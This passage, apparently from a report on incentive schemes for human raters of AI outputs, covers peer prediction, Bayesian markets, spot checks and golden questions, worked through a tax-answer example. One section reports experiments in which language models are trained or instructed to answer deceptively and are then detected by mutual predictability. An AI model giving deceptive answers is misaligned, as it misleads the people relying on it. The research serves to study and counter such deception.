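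In a threshold bet, the rater instead picks one of the two answers and wins the prize if it gets a rating above some cutoff. The requester can draw the cutoff at random after the rater has chosen, so nobody has to know in advance which cutoffs are reasonable.

The smallest version needs four raters, two for each answer. An answer's rating is then the verdict of one other rater, and the threshold bet pays if that rater says "sound". If the other raters are honest, the chances of winning are as follows.

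| Bet | After seeing a flaw | After seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| Top-flop: own answer rates higher | 12% | 17% |
| Top-flop: own answer rates lower | 32% | 12% |
| Threshold: own answer | 60% | 85% |
| Threshold: random answer | 80% | 80% |

Raters who saw a flaw should bet against their own answer, and raters who saw none should bet on it. The random answer serves the same purpose as the 80-cent price in peer betting because it represents what the rater would have expected before reading, a figure the requester doesn't need to know.

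Raters don't have to agree on what share of the AI system's answers are sound. One may think 80% and another 60%, and both can still do best by being honest. Each rater only has to expect the same of every answer before reading it, and to see their own judgement as more closely linked to the rating of the answer they read than to the rating of another answer. Top-flop bets also require the two ratings to be independent. Because the prize is fixed, raters' attitudes to risk don't matter, as in the probability version of BDM.

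The condition that raters expect the same of every answer fails if the requester mixes easy topics with hard ones. Suppose answers about depreciating farm equipment are sound only half the time. A rater who sees no flaw in one expects 75% of colleagues to call it sound. If the comparison could be any tax answer, and on average 80% of raters call a tax answer sound, the rater does best to bet against the answer they read, even though they think it is probably sound. The requester should draw the comparison from answers of the same kind.

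Top-flop bets are much cheaper than threshold bets here. Reading raises the chance of winning by 4 percentage points in both, so the prize has to be $12.50 to cover 50 cents of reading time. Honest raters win 20% of top-flop bets and 84% of threshold bets, so the average payment is $2.50 for a top-flop bet and $10.50 for a threshold bet. If all raters bet on their own answers regardless of quality, they all win with threshold bets but only tie with top-flop bets.

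Baillon and Xu's bets can also use a rating from outside the scheme, such as the share of users who later give the answer a thumbs-up. A rater's incentive to be honest then doesn't depend on other raters being honest. The rating doesn't have to be unbiased, because users who like polished writing presumably like it in both answers. But raters must not know the rating when they bet, and the requester must not be able to manipulate it.

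### Using the profits to judge the answer

Raters who are paid for honest verdicts can still disagree, and the requester must then decide which verdict to accept. In *Follow the money, not the majority*, Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025) accept the verdict of the raters who make money in a Bayesian market. For example, if the raters who said "sound" make money, the requester concludes that the answer is sound.

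This works in theory because raters are always somewhat uncertain. In the tax example, raters trade at prices from 60 to 85 cents. The claim pays 90 cents if the answer is sound, which is more than any buyer paid, and 40 cents if it is flawed, which is less than any seller received. With enough honest raters, only those who were right make a profit, even though nobody has checked the answer.

A majority vote would also work in that example, but it fails if more than half of the raters miss a typical flaw. If flawed answers look sound to 55% of raters, the majority calls every answer sound. The claim then pays 55 cents when an answer is flawed, but raters who saw a flaw value the claim at about 71 cents and those who saw none at about 85 cents, so the sellers still make money.

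*Making Crowds Wiser* (Tereick, 2021), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of this work, describes the mechanism and an experiment in detail. Each rater gets their own random price. If everyone shared a price of 50 cents, the requester would learn only that buyers were willing to pay more than that. With many different prices, the requester can see roughly where buyers and sellers stop trading. Asking raters for their reservation prices, as BDM does, would reveal this directly, but accepting or refusing one offer takes less thought.

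In the experiment, 473 American students drew a yellow or blue ball from one of two urns whose contents they knew, and guessed which urn it came from. They could then bet on how many of 100 participants would make the same guess. Another 462 students predicted that number instead of betting on it. The researchers used those predictions to test the "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that is more common than the group predicted.

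In 24 of the 30 tasks, the more common colour was the same in both urns, so a majority vote could do no better than chance. The table shows how often each method picked the right urn in simulated groups of 100. The majority vote is based on the guesses of students who bet.

| Method | Majority is a good guide | Majority is no guide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 99.7% | 53.8% |
| Average profits | 87.3% | 62.8% |
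| Profits estimated from fitted curves | 91.5% | 75.0% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | 93.2% | 73.9% |

Simply comparing average profits worked poorly because people traded erratically. They accepted about 30% of the bets that were certain to lose money if everyone was honest, and refused about 10% of those that were certain to win. The researchers got better results by fitting smooth supply and demand curves to the decisions and calculating what each side should have earned. Even then, judging answers by profits was less accurate than counting votes when the majority was usually right. The method therefore suits a requester only if they have reason to think that flaws usually fool most raters.

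The experiment provides little evidence that the bets made people honest. Students who could bet guessed the urn indicated by their ball 87.6% of the time, compared with 87.8% for students who only made predictions and whose pay gave them no such incentive to guess honestly. Each additional honest guess was associated with only about one penny more in earnings, and people had no obvious reason to lie about a ball. The urns also gave everyone the same accurate information about the possible shares, which raters of AI outputs wouldn't have.

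### When most raters miss the same flaw

Choosing the answer that the bets favor can correct a mistaken majority when raters know how many people a flaw usually fools. This is harder when a flaw fools unusually many people, such as the wrong tax threshold that only one rater in ten notices. A rater who spots that error, and knows how few others will, expects 90% of them to answer "sound".

Under the ordinary BDM question, this rater truthfully states a price of 90 cents, while a rater who saw nothing wrong states 85 cents. A requester who takes high prices as a sign of quality will conclude that the one person who found the error rated the answer most highly.

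The other schemes reward the rater for hiding the error. In a Bayesian market with the usual trading range, the rater gains an average of 4.4 cents by saying "sound" and buying, but nothing by saying "flawed". In peer betting, they gain 10 cents by saying "sound" and lose 10 cents by saying "flawed". In the four-rater top-flop bet, they win 18% of the time by betting on the answer and 8% of the time by betting against it.

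Less persuasive flaws don't always cause this problem. The table shows how many of the other raters can miss a flaw before a rater who is certain of it does better by calling the answer sound.

| Payment rule | Share of other raters the flaw can fool |
|---|---|
| Matching bonus | 50% |
| Miller and colleagues' scored forecast | 72.5% |
| Bayesian market | 72.5% |
| Peer betting at 80 cents | 80% |
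| Four-rater top-flop or threshold bet | 80% |

These limits apply to raters who know how persuasive the flaw is. A rater who doesn't know will report the flaw honestly but lose money. Sellers in the Bayesian market receive 72.5 cents on average and pay out 90 cents, so they lose an average of 17.5 cents per trade.

Judging the answer by who profits also fails here. The claim pays 90 cents whether the answer is sound or has a flaw that fools 90% of raters, so the buyers profit in both cases and the requester concludes that the answer is sound even when it is flawed.

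Baillon acknowledges that his market can fail when experts and non-experts trade together, because two people who give the same verdict may have different expectations of how the group will answer. The requester could run a separate market for tax specialists. If 70% of them notice the wrong threshold, a specialist who sees it expects only 30% of the others to say "sound" and can profit by reporting the error. But if most specialists knew only the old threshold, one who knew the new one would again earn more by saying "sound".

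## Comparing raters across many tasks

Under several of the payment rules described so far, raters can earn more by ignoring the answers, a weakness unrelated to persuasive flaws. Under Miller and colleagues' scored forecasts, for example, honest raters earn 12.25 cents on average. If they all call every answer "flawed" instead, they earn 36.25 cents each, and no rater can earn more by being the only one to read the answers.

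In an uninformative equilibrium, all raters give reports unrelated to quality and none gains by changing alone. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings about two raters who each give one of two verdicts on a single item. Jurca and Faltings showed that any payment rule that uses only these verdicts and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty. To avoid this, a requester has to compare the raters on several items.

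### What people do when they can coordinate

Miller and colleagues thought raters would probably settle on honesty, because they can't easily communicate and many of them prefer to tell the truth. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with almost 2,000 online workers. In each round, a group of three or four players visited a house on Halloween, and each player received either M&M's or gummy bears. Half of the houses gave out M&M's 20% of the time, and the other half gave them out 70% of the time. Each player privately saw their own sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check, so he paid each player according to what the others claimed. Each group played 20 or 30 rounds, and players saw a summary of one another's earlier claims.

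| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 5% or fewer |
| Agreeing on either sweet pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | Under 4% |
| Four players, and one gains by breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | None |
| Four players, and a unanimous claim pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | None |

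Under the rule in the first row, the share of games in which everybody claimed M&M's regardless of what they got rose from 8% to about 46%. Under the rules in the last two rows, few groups settled on an uninformative equilibrium, but the players didn't become honest. Other people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two thirds of them told the truth throughout.

Honesty took no effort in this game, whereas rating a tax answer honestly requires reading it, which helps explain why flat pay did so well. Coordination was also easier because the players stayed in the same small groups and were told they could claim either sweet. Shnayder and colleagues mention a 2014 study by Faltings and co-authors in which uninformative equilibria weren't a problem, perhaps because people could give many different answers and so had trouble coordinating on one. But the last row of the table suggests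 that designers can't count on raters to be honest just because honesty pays better than a unanimous lie.

### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule in 2013 under which unanimous lies earn nothing. For the tax example, it works like this:

1. Two raters each judge a batch of answers. The batches overlap, but the raters don't know which answers they share.
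2. The requester picks an answer that both raters judged and pays each of them $1 if their verdicts match.
3. The requester picks two other answers, one from each batch, and deducts $1 from each rater if the first rater's verdict on one matches the second rater's verdict on the other.

Honest raters both call the same answer sound 68% of the time and both call it flawed 8% of the time, so they match on 76% of shared answers. Their verdicts on different answers are unrelated. Each of them says "sound" 80% of the time, so these verdicts match with probability

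0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

The average payment for honesty is therefore 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08, or 8 cents. Two raters who always say "sound" earn nothing, because they match on every pair of different answers as well as on every shared answer. A rater who doesn't read the answers earns nothing on average whatever the other rater does, because the two raters' verdicts match equally often on shared and on different answers.

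The rule gives raters the same incentives as peer betting at a price of 80 cents, but the deduction replaces the price, so the requester no longer has to know how often raters say "sound". Like peer betting, it rewards raters for hiding a flaw that they know more than 80% of the others will miss.

Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, use a version in which every item counts. Their example is two hospitals that label the same medical images as benign or malignant. With N items, each hospital's score is

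(matches on the same item) / N − (matches on different items) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose one rater judges five tax answers sound, sound, flawed, sound and sound, and the other judges them sound, flawed, flawed, sound and sound. They match on four of the five, or 80%. Of the 20 ways to pair one rater's verdict with the other's verdict on a different answer, 10 match, or 50%. Each rater's score is the difference, 0.30.

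If reading an answer costs a rater 50 cents and the requester pays for every answer the rater reads, the requester has to multiply the payments by at least $6.25, because 0.08 × $6.25 is 50 cents. In the three-step version, if only half of a rater's answers count as shared, the multiplier has to be at least $12.50.

Luck plays a large part in these payments. With the $6.25 multiplier, an honest rater in the three-step version gains $6.25 on 24% of the shared answers, loses $6.25 on 16% and gets nothing on the rest. Even after 100 shared answers, each with its own deduction, the rater has about a 10% chance of owing money overall. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, link this variability to unfairness and to how well participants can learn from what they earn. A requester can reduce the variability by averaging the deduction over many pairs of answers,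 and can add a flat fee so that raters rarely owe anything.

Reading is also worth less when other raters don't read. If half of them call everything sound, an honest rater earns 4 cents instead of 8 before the multiplier. With a multiplier of $12.50, reading covers its 50-cent cost as long as at least half of the others read. If nobody else reads, a careful rater earns nothing and loses the 50 cents, so not reading is still an equilibrium, and an uninformative one. But raters no longer earn more in that equilibrium than in the honest one.

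The rule works only if raters don't know which answers they share. A rater who knew could say "sound" on shared answers and "flawed" on the others. With an honest partner, this would earn 80 − 20 = 60 cents on average without reading anything. As with top-flop bets, the answers also have to look alike before anyone reads them. Otherwise, raters can earn money just by calling every answer on a hard topic flawed.

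### More than two verdicts

A requester may want grades from 1 to 5 instead of a simple verdict. Plain matching then gives raters a reason to merge adjacent grades. If one rater thinks an answer deserves a 2, others are more likely than usual to give it a 1, a 2 or a 3. Two raters who both report every 2 as a 1 therefore earn more than two honest raters.

Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement rule removes this incentive by changing what counts as a match. Two grades match if raters give that pair to the same answer more often than to different answers. For grades i and j, the requester calculates

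Δ(i, j) = P(i and j on the same answer) − P(i) × P(j)

and treats the pair as a match when this number is positive. With only two verdicts, the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's. In the tax example the numbers are:

| | Second rater says "sound" | Second rater says "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| First rater says "sound" | 0.68 − 0.64 = 0.04 | 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04 |
| First rater says "flawed" | 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04 | 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04 |

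The table also shows why honest reporting pays best. Honest raters earn the sum of all the positive entries, here 0.08, while other ways of reporting leave out some of these or include negative ones. A rater who always gives the same grade earns the sum of a whole row or column, which is zero.

Shnayder and colleagues call the result informed truthfulness, meaning that no joint strategy pays more than honesty and any strategy that ignores the items pays strictly less. Some other strategies can pay as much as honesty. If people who see an ape often disagree about whether to call it an ape or a monkey, the rule may treat the two labels as interchangeable, and raters then lose nothing by using "monkey" for both. Raters who all swap "sound" and "flawed" also earn as much as honest ones, though they have no obvious reason to do so.

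Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments by students on a large online course platform, covering 104 questions. Plain matching was safe for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more.

The requester needs to know only which pairs of grades two raters give to the same answer more often than chance, and can learn this from the reports. The reports on each half of the answers determine which grades count as a match in the other half, so raters' reports on an answer can't change the rule used to score it. With enough answers, no strategy pays more than slightly better than honest reporting. The number of answers the proof requires grows with the cube of the number of grades.

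There is little evidence on whether correlated agreement changes what people do. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a 2020 trial on long-range forecasting in which correlated agreement determined part of one group's rewards. On average, every group's forecasts were worse than random guesses, so the trial can't settle the question.

### When raters agree about the wrong thing

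These proofs assume that raters can base their reports only on their judgement of quality, but raters can also use features that anyone can see at a glance. Suppose that 80% of the tax answers have tidy formatting, which is unrelated to whether they are sound, and that every rater, without reading the answers, says "sound" if an answer is tidy and "flawed" if it isn't. Their reports match on 100% of shared answers and on 68% of different ones, so they earn 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 on average, four times the honest payment.

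A larger multiplier doesn't help, because it increases both payments by the same factor. At $6.25, raters who judge by formatting earn $2 an answer, while honest ones earn 50 cents, which only covers their cost of reading. If all raters can see a feature, and a share f of answers have it, reporting it pays 2f(1 − f) before the multiplier. This is more than the 0.08 that honest raters earn whenever between about 4% and 96% of answers have the feature. A feature that half of the answers have pays 0.50, the most that any pair of raters can earn with two verdicts, even if they judge quality perfectly.

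Honesty is still an equilibrium, because a rater who judges by formatting while everyone else reads earns nothing. But if a share t of the other raters judge by formatting and the rest are honest, judging by formatting pays 0.32t and honesty pays 0.08(1 − t). Formatting pays better once more than a fifth of the others use it, even if reading is free. If reading costs 50 cents and the multiplier is $12.50, the threshold falls to a tenth.

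Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that other payment rules share this problem. If a rule uses only the raters' reports, works for any group of three or more raters, and doesn't require the requester to know in advance how raters' judgements are related, then in some situations all raters would be better off reporting something other than quality.

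If raters' impressions of formatting agree exactly as often as their judgements of quality do, reports about formatting look just like honest reports, and any such rule pays the same for both. Forming a judgement of quality costs 50 cents and noticing the formatting costs nothing, so every rater prefers to report formatting. The theorem shows that such situations exist for every rule, but not that they are common. In the tax example, tidy formatting was enough to create one.

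It is less clear how raters would settle on a feature without discussing it. *Trick or Treat* lists several forums where online workers exchange information about tasks, but raters may not need to talk, since hurried raters tend to rely on the same superficial cues. A rater who skims and marks the tidy answers "sound" may not know that others are doing the same, but will still earn more than one who reads the answers.

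Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that correlated agreement avoids it if honest reports earn more than the best possible payment from reporting any other feature. A requester can get closer to meeting this condition by removing formatting, or by formatting the same answer differently for different raters so that they don't share the cue. An answer's length and topic are harder to hide. The requester can also pay for agreement with a trusted specialist on a random sample of answers, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend.

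### Bonuses with a cutoff

Requesters often give a bonus to raters who score above a cutoff, or stop hiring those who score below one, instead of paying in proportion to the score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can undo the truthfulness guarantee, because the guarantee covers only the average score.

Suppose the requester calculates Kong and colleagues' score over ten answers and drops anyone who scores below zero. An honest rater with an honest partner averages 0.08, but scores below zero about 26% of the time through bad luck. A rater who always says "sound" scores exactly zero every time and is never dropped. The cutoff therefore favors this rater over the honest one, who would earn more on average if pay were proportional to the score.

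Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules with a stronger property, stochastic dominance. Under such a rule, an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any cutoff score, provided the other raters are honest. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score. None of the existing rules they examine has this property without strong assumptions about the raters' judgements.

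One solution is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as in the probability version of BDM. Because there are only two outcomes, a higher average score simply means a better chance of winning. But a single lottery wastes most of the information in a large batch. Zhang and colleagues measure this by comparing how much a score responds to effort with how much it varies by luck. With 100 answers and plain matching, one lottery cuts this measure by a factor of ten. The requester can recover part of the loss by splitting the batch into small groups and running a lottery for each.

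Zhang and colleagues propose a different rule, enforced agreement, for questions with two possible verdicts. The requester decides in advance how many of each verdict to count, say 80 "sound" and 20 "flawed" out of 100. If a rater says "sound" 90 times, the requester changes ten of those verdicts, chosen at random, to "flawed", then pays the rater for each match with another rater. Someone who says "sound" every time gets 20 random "flawed" verdicts and matches an honest partner about 68 times, compared with about 76 for an honest rater. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule has the stronger property as long as seeing a flaw makes a rater expect others to see one too. The proof doesn't extend to three or more verdicts.

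They also simulated 50 raters and 500 tasks, using agreement rates from real labels for chemical compounds. Enforced agreement with a bonus for roughly the top quarter of scores was the cheapest way to get a given level of effort, and its advantage grew as the target level rose. The simulated raters chose their effort by formula, and real workers might respond differently to a bonus that most of them miss.

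Enforcing agreement doesn't solve the formatting problem. The stronger property applies when one dishonest rater is compared with honest colleagues. It doesn't cover a whole group that judges by formatting, and the raters in such a group would match on nearly all 100 answers.

### Comparisons of responses and delayed answers

Most of this theory is about judging one item at a time, whereas RLHF usually relies on comparisons between two responses. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters who choose how much effort to put into comparing responses and whether to report honestly. They define three properties a payment rule should have, concerning uninformative equilibria, honest reporting and effort, and propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement. They say they hope to prove that it has all three properties, but they have not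 yet done so.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that their method makes honest reporting the best strategy for questions whose answers become known later. In their example, a navigation app asks drivers which of two AI-generated traffic reports is right. The app takes a weighted average of the drivers' opinions and uses it to train the AI. Once data from road sensors arrive, the app gives more weight to drivers who were accurate. Hao and Duan assume that drivers want influence over the average, which they keep by reporting honestly.

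Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with always following the most accurate driver. Under their method, regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds produces only about ten times as much regret, and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They show that taking the median opinion doesn't achieve this, because it never gives full weight to the best driver. Medians worked better for Kleine Buening and colleagues, who wanted to balance different preferences rather than find a correct answer. Hao and Duan's method can't help with tax answers that nobody ever checks, because it requires the correct answer to become known eventually.

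### Scoring language models by mutual predictability

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models instead of people. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give its answer, first without help and then after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is

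log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

A participant scores well if its answer helps the expert predict what the other participants wrote. The expert can be much weaker than the participants, and nobody needs to know the correct answer.

In the tax example with simple verdicts, the expert gives a 20% chance that a rater will say "flawed", which rises to 40% when it is given another rater's "flawed" verdict. A rater who saw a flaw and reports it scores log(0.40/0.20) = 0.69 if the other rater says "flawed" and log(0.60/0.80) = −0.29 if the other says "sound", using natural logarithms. That rater averages 0.10 for reporting the flaw and −0.08 for hiding it. This is Miller and colleagues' scored forecast with a different scoring formula, and with a language model supplying the forecasts that the requester used to need.

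Qiu and colleagues adapt a known theorem that honesty by all participants and experts is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any of them more on average. Like Prelec's truth serum, this theorem requires a common prior, which they call unrealistic because people have different experiences and developers train models on different data. Their second theorem doesn't require one. If the participants and experts are numerous and representative of the same population, and their beliefs don't differ too much, nobody can gain more than a small amount by being dishonest while everyone else is honest.

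Neither theorem covers collusion, and both assume that a participant's report depends only on its own honest answer, so shared features are a problem here too. Honest raters in the tax example would score 0.028 on average. If they all reported tidy formatting instead, and the expert had learned to expect this, they would score 0.50, or 18 times as much.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to give deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse this by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each pair containing a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

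Qiu and colleagues also instructed copies of the same model to answer either honestly or deceptively. A model judging the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on an informant, so the informant's honesty matters more than it would to a capable juror who can work out the case alone.

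The results depend heavily on which expert the requester uses. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. In another test, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters did better than any of the experts (0.24). Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by trying several on questions with known answers, so a requester still needs some questions of that kind.

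The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. When Qiu and colleagues averaged both within subjects, it was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. This suggests that scores may be a poor guide to accuracy on questions such as what this year's tax threshold is, which depend more on knowing a fact than on reasoning.

They also varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored better than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored better when half the group was deceptive, and the results were mixed when three of the four were.

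### What the model results mean for paid raters

These experiments provide some evidence that mutual predictability can separate honest answers from deceptive ones. The method could also be useful for people's work, because it handles free text of several hundred words. A requester could ask raters to explain their verdicts and use a language model to score how well each explanation predicts the others.

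The experiments don't show that paying people by this score would make them honest. A training algorithm changed the models directly, making high-scoring answers more likely over 120,000 comparisons. A human rater has to decide whether to be honest based on far fewer payments, has to work out what they reward, and may not believe the explanation. The honest and deceptive models were also told how to behave, and none of them had to give up 50 cents' worth of time to read an answer.

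People can also look for ways to earn more with less work. The players in *Trick or Treat* learned within 20 rounds that they could all claim M&M's. A requester could test mutual predictability before paying anyone by it, first on old explanations from raters whose carefulness is known, and then on a group told how the score works and invited to exploit it.

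## Checking a share of the work and paying for effort

A requester who can get even a few answers checked doesn't have to base all payments on other raters' reports. Suppose a tax specialist charges $10 to check whether an answer is sound. Checking 1,000 answers would cost $10,000, but checking 100 of them costs $1,000 and is enough to make the probability question usable again.

### The probability question with random checks

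Raters state the chance that each answer is sound, and the prize is $20, as before. After they report, the requester picks a random tenth of the answers, sends them to the specialist and runs the BDM draw only on those. For the other answers, raters get a flat fee that doesn't depend on what they said.

A report now matters only if the requester checks the answer, and the rater then faces the same choice as before. A rater who saw a flaw therefore still does best by stating 40%. Stating 60% costs the rater 40 cents if the requester checks the answer, or 4 cents on average. The average prize payment falls from $16.80 to $1.68 per answer.

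A rater's report must not affect the chance that the answer is checked. Requesters will want to check the answers that raters doubt, but checking those more often rewards raters for overstating their doubt, because only checked answers can win prizes. Suppose a requester checks 30% of the answers that raters put below 50%, and 10% of the rest. A rater who saw no flaw then wins $1.81 on average by honestly stating 90%, and $4.93 by stating 49%. The requester can still send doubtful answers to the specialist, but should pay prizes only on a separate random sample.

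Getting raters to read carefully costs much more than getting them to report honestly. When the requester checks an answer, a rater who never opened it can state an 80% chance that it is correct and win the prize 82% of the time, while a careful, honest rater wins 84% of the time. With a $20 prize and one answer in ten checked, reading earns the rater an extra 4 cents per answer on average but costs 50 cents in effort. The prize would have to be $250 to cover that cost, which would bring the average payment to $21 per answer.

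Most of that money rewards raters for something they could have guessed, namely that the answer is probably sound. The requester can avoid this by asking about flaws instead and, as in Danz and colleagues' cutoff question, offering a single choice between two bets:

- $62.50 if the answer is flawed;
- a ticket with a 20% chance of $62.50.

As before, neither the first bet nor the ticket pays unless the requester checks the answer. A rater who saw a flaw should take the first bet, which wins 60% of the time. One who saw none should take the ticket, which wins 20% of the time, because the first bet would win only 10% of the time. A rater who hasn't read the answer wins 20% of the time with either. Reading raises the average chance of winning to 28%, just enough to cover the 50 cents, and the average payment is $1.75. The requester has to know roughly what share of answers are flawed, but can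 estimate it from the random checks.

### Answers that nobody can check

Raters must not be able to tell which answers the requester will check, and the answers that can be checked must resemble the ones that can't. The requester can easily meet the first condition by drawing the answers to check after the raters report, perhaps using a public lottery number so that raters can confirm the draw was random.

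The second is harder. Suppose the specialist can settle questions about home offices, but not about a deduction that became law last month and no court has interpreted. Raters who recognise the new deduction know that no bet on it will pay out, so they have no financial reason to read those answers. A rater who only suspects this, and puts the chance of a check at 2% rather than 10%, expects to lose only 0.8 cents by stating 60% instead of 40%.

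The hardest AI outputs are unlikely to meet this condition, because they are too difficult for anyone to check. A specialist can verify a paragraph about a tax threshold in minutes, but may never be able to verify a long plan whose flaws would take years to appear. Raters can usually tell from length and subject which outputs can be checked. The checks may also overstate raters' accuracy, since a rater who judges 84% of the checkable answers correctly could be right much less often about the others.

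A requester can reduce the problem by drawing the sample first and then spending as much as needed to verify the answers in it. Five thorough checks give raters the same average incentive as 100 cheap ones if the prizes are 20 times as large. But some answers can't be verified however much the requester spends, and for those the requester can only hope that raters keep the habits they formed on answers that can be.

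### Combining checks with peer-based pay

Gao and colleagues, who proved that raters can exploit shared features such as formatting, found that paying a flat fee for unchecked answers is usually better than basing pay on comparisons between raters' reports. With a flat fee, a rater's pay doesn't depend on other raters' reports, so careful, honest reporting can be a dominant strategy. They also proved that this takes fewer checks than a scheme combining checks with comparisons needs just to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. This result holds for every suitable peer-prediction rule they knew of.

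In the tax example, raters who all judge by tidy formatting earn 0.32 per answer under Kong and colleagues' score, before any multiplier, while honest raters earn 0.08. If raters are scored against the specialist instead of a second rater, honest raters earn 0.16 and those who judge by formatting earn nothing. A requester who scored some answers against the specialist and the rest against peers would have to check more than 60% of the answers before honesty paid better than judging by formatting, even if reading took no effort. If the requester pays a flat fee for the unchecked answers instead, honesty can pay better at any rate of checking, provided the prizes are large enough.

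Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, are more optimistic about peer-based pay. They measure a peer-based rule by the share of tasks a requester would have to check to motivate the same effort at the same cost. They simulated 50 raters who each judged 50 tasks with four possible answers and earned more for better scores. For a moderate level of effort, the requester would have to check more than 60% of the tasks to match plain matching, and slightly less than 50% to match correlated agreement.

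These simulated raters always reported what they saw and differed only in effort, so they couldn't coordinate on formatting. The four answers were also about equally common, which suits plain matching much better than the tax example does. The result supports peer-based pay for raters who are honest but lazy, but it doesn't address Gao and colleagues' concern.

Xu and colleagues also describe a way to estimate this measure without knowing any correct answers. The requester takes old reports, replaces a few of one rater's reports with random ones, and measures how far that rater's score drops compared with the usual spread of scores. If the drop is small compared with that spread, the rule will do little to reward effort.

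### Golden questions

Requesters also use checks to decide which raters to keep, but this can require many checks per rater. In their study of careless raters, Liu and colleagues calculated that an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell fully careful raters from less careful ones. This was for three datasets in which most preferences were unclear. They point out that a company that could afford this every week could hire the experts to do the rating instead.

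It is even harder to tell raters apart in the tax example, where a careful rater is right 84% of the time and one who approves everything is right 80% of the time. The requester would need to check about 800 answers to distinguish them, accepting a 5% chance of passing the careless rater and a 10% chance of failing the careful one. Testing raters on answers already known to be flawed is much more efficient. The careful rater catches 60% of flawed answers, so she would miss five in a row only 1% of the time, while the careless rater would always miss all five.

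A golden question is an item whose correct answer the requester already knows, mixed in with ordinary items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that can't see how careful a rater is. The company pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the rater's answers to n golden questions indicate enough care. The rater knows this and weighs the chance of the bonus against the effort.

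If raters' carefulness were fixed, a longer test would quickly become almost perfect, with the chance of failing a good rater falling exponentially as n grew. But raters respond to the test. Once a long test makes a pass nearly certain for anyone well above the cutoff, a rater can ease off and still collect the bonus. To prevent this, the company has to keep the cutoff only just below the level of care it wants, where bad luck still fails some good raters. The chance of failing one therefore shrinks only in proportion to

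1 / √(n log n)

The company does less well than it would if it could observe raters' care directly. Going from 100 golden questions to 400 divides this shortfall by about 2.3. Paying in proportion to the score works better by this measure, because the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of golden questions, so four times as many questions cut it to a quarter. But the company has less control over exactly how careful raters are.

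Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions should have nearly certain answers and should look like the ordinary items. They select these questions with a reward model, taking the response pairs for which its confidence is highest. In most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

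They then tested two kinds of golden question on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions, and could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by getting both golden questions right. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which response to select. The table shows how accurate people were on the remaining seven pairs.

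| Type of golden question | People who got both right | People who got at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells people which response to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions were better at separating good raters from bad ones, as the theory predicts, but with groups this small, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made people more careful, because everyone could earn it.

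The two golden questions were also probably very easy, because they were chosen from the pairs about which a reward model was most confident, with estimated probabilities above 99.99%. Getting them right shows that a rater was paying attention, but not that they can spot a subtle error. For tax answers, a better golden question would contain an error such as a wrong threshold, which a specialist can be certain about even if 40% of careful raters miss it.

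A requester without any known answers can show raters some items twice. In Liu and colleagues' model, a rater who is careful on a share η of items gives the same label both times with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for honest changes of mind. If δ is 10%, a fully careful rater is consistent 95% of the time and one who is careful half the time is consistent 72.5% of the time. This catches raters who click at random, but a rater who calls everything sound will be perfectly consistent.

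### Why accuracy pay fails when the AI is rarely wrong

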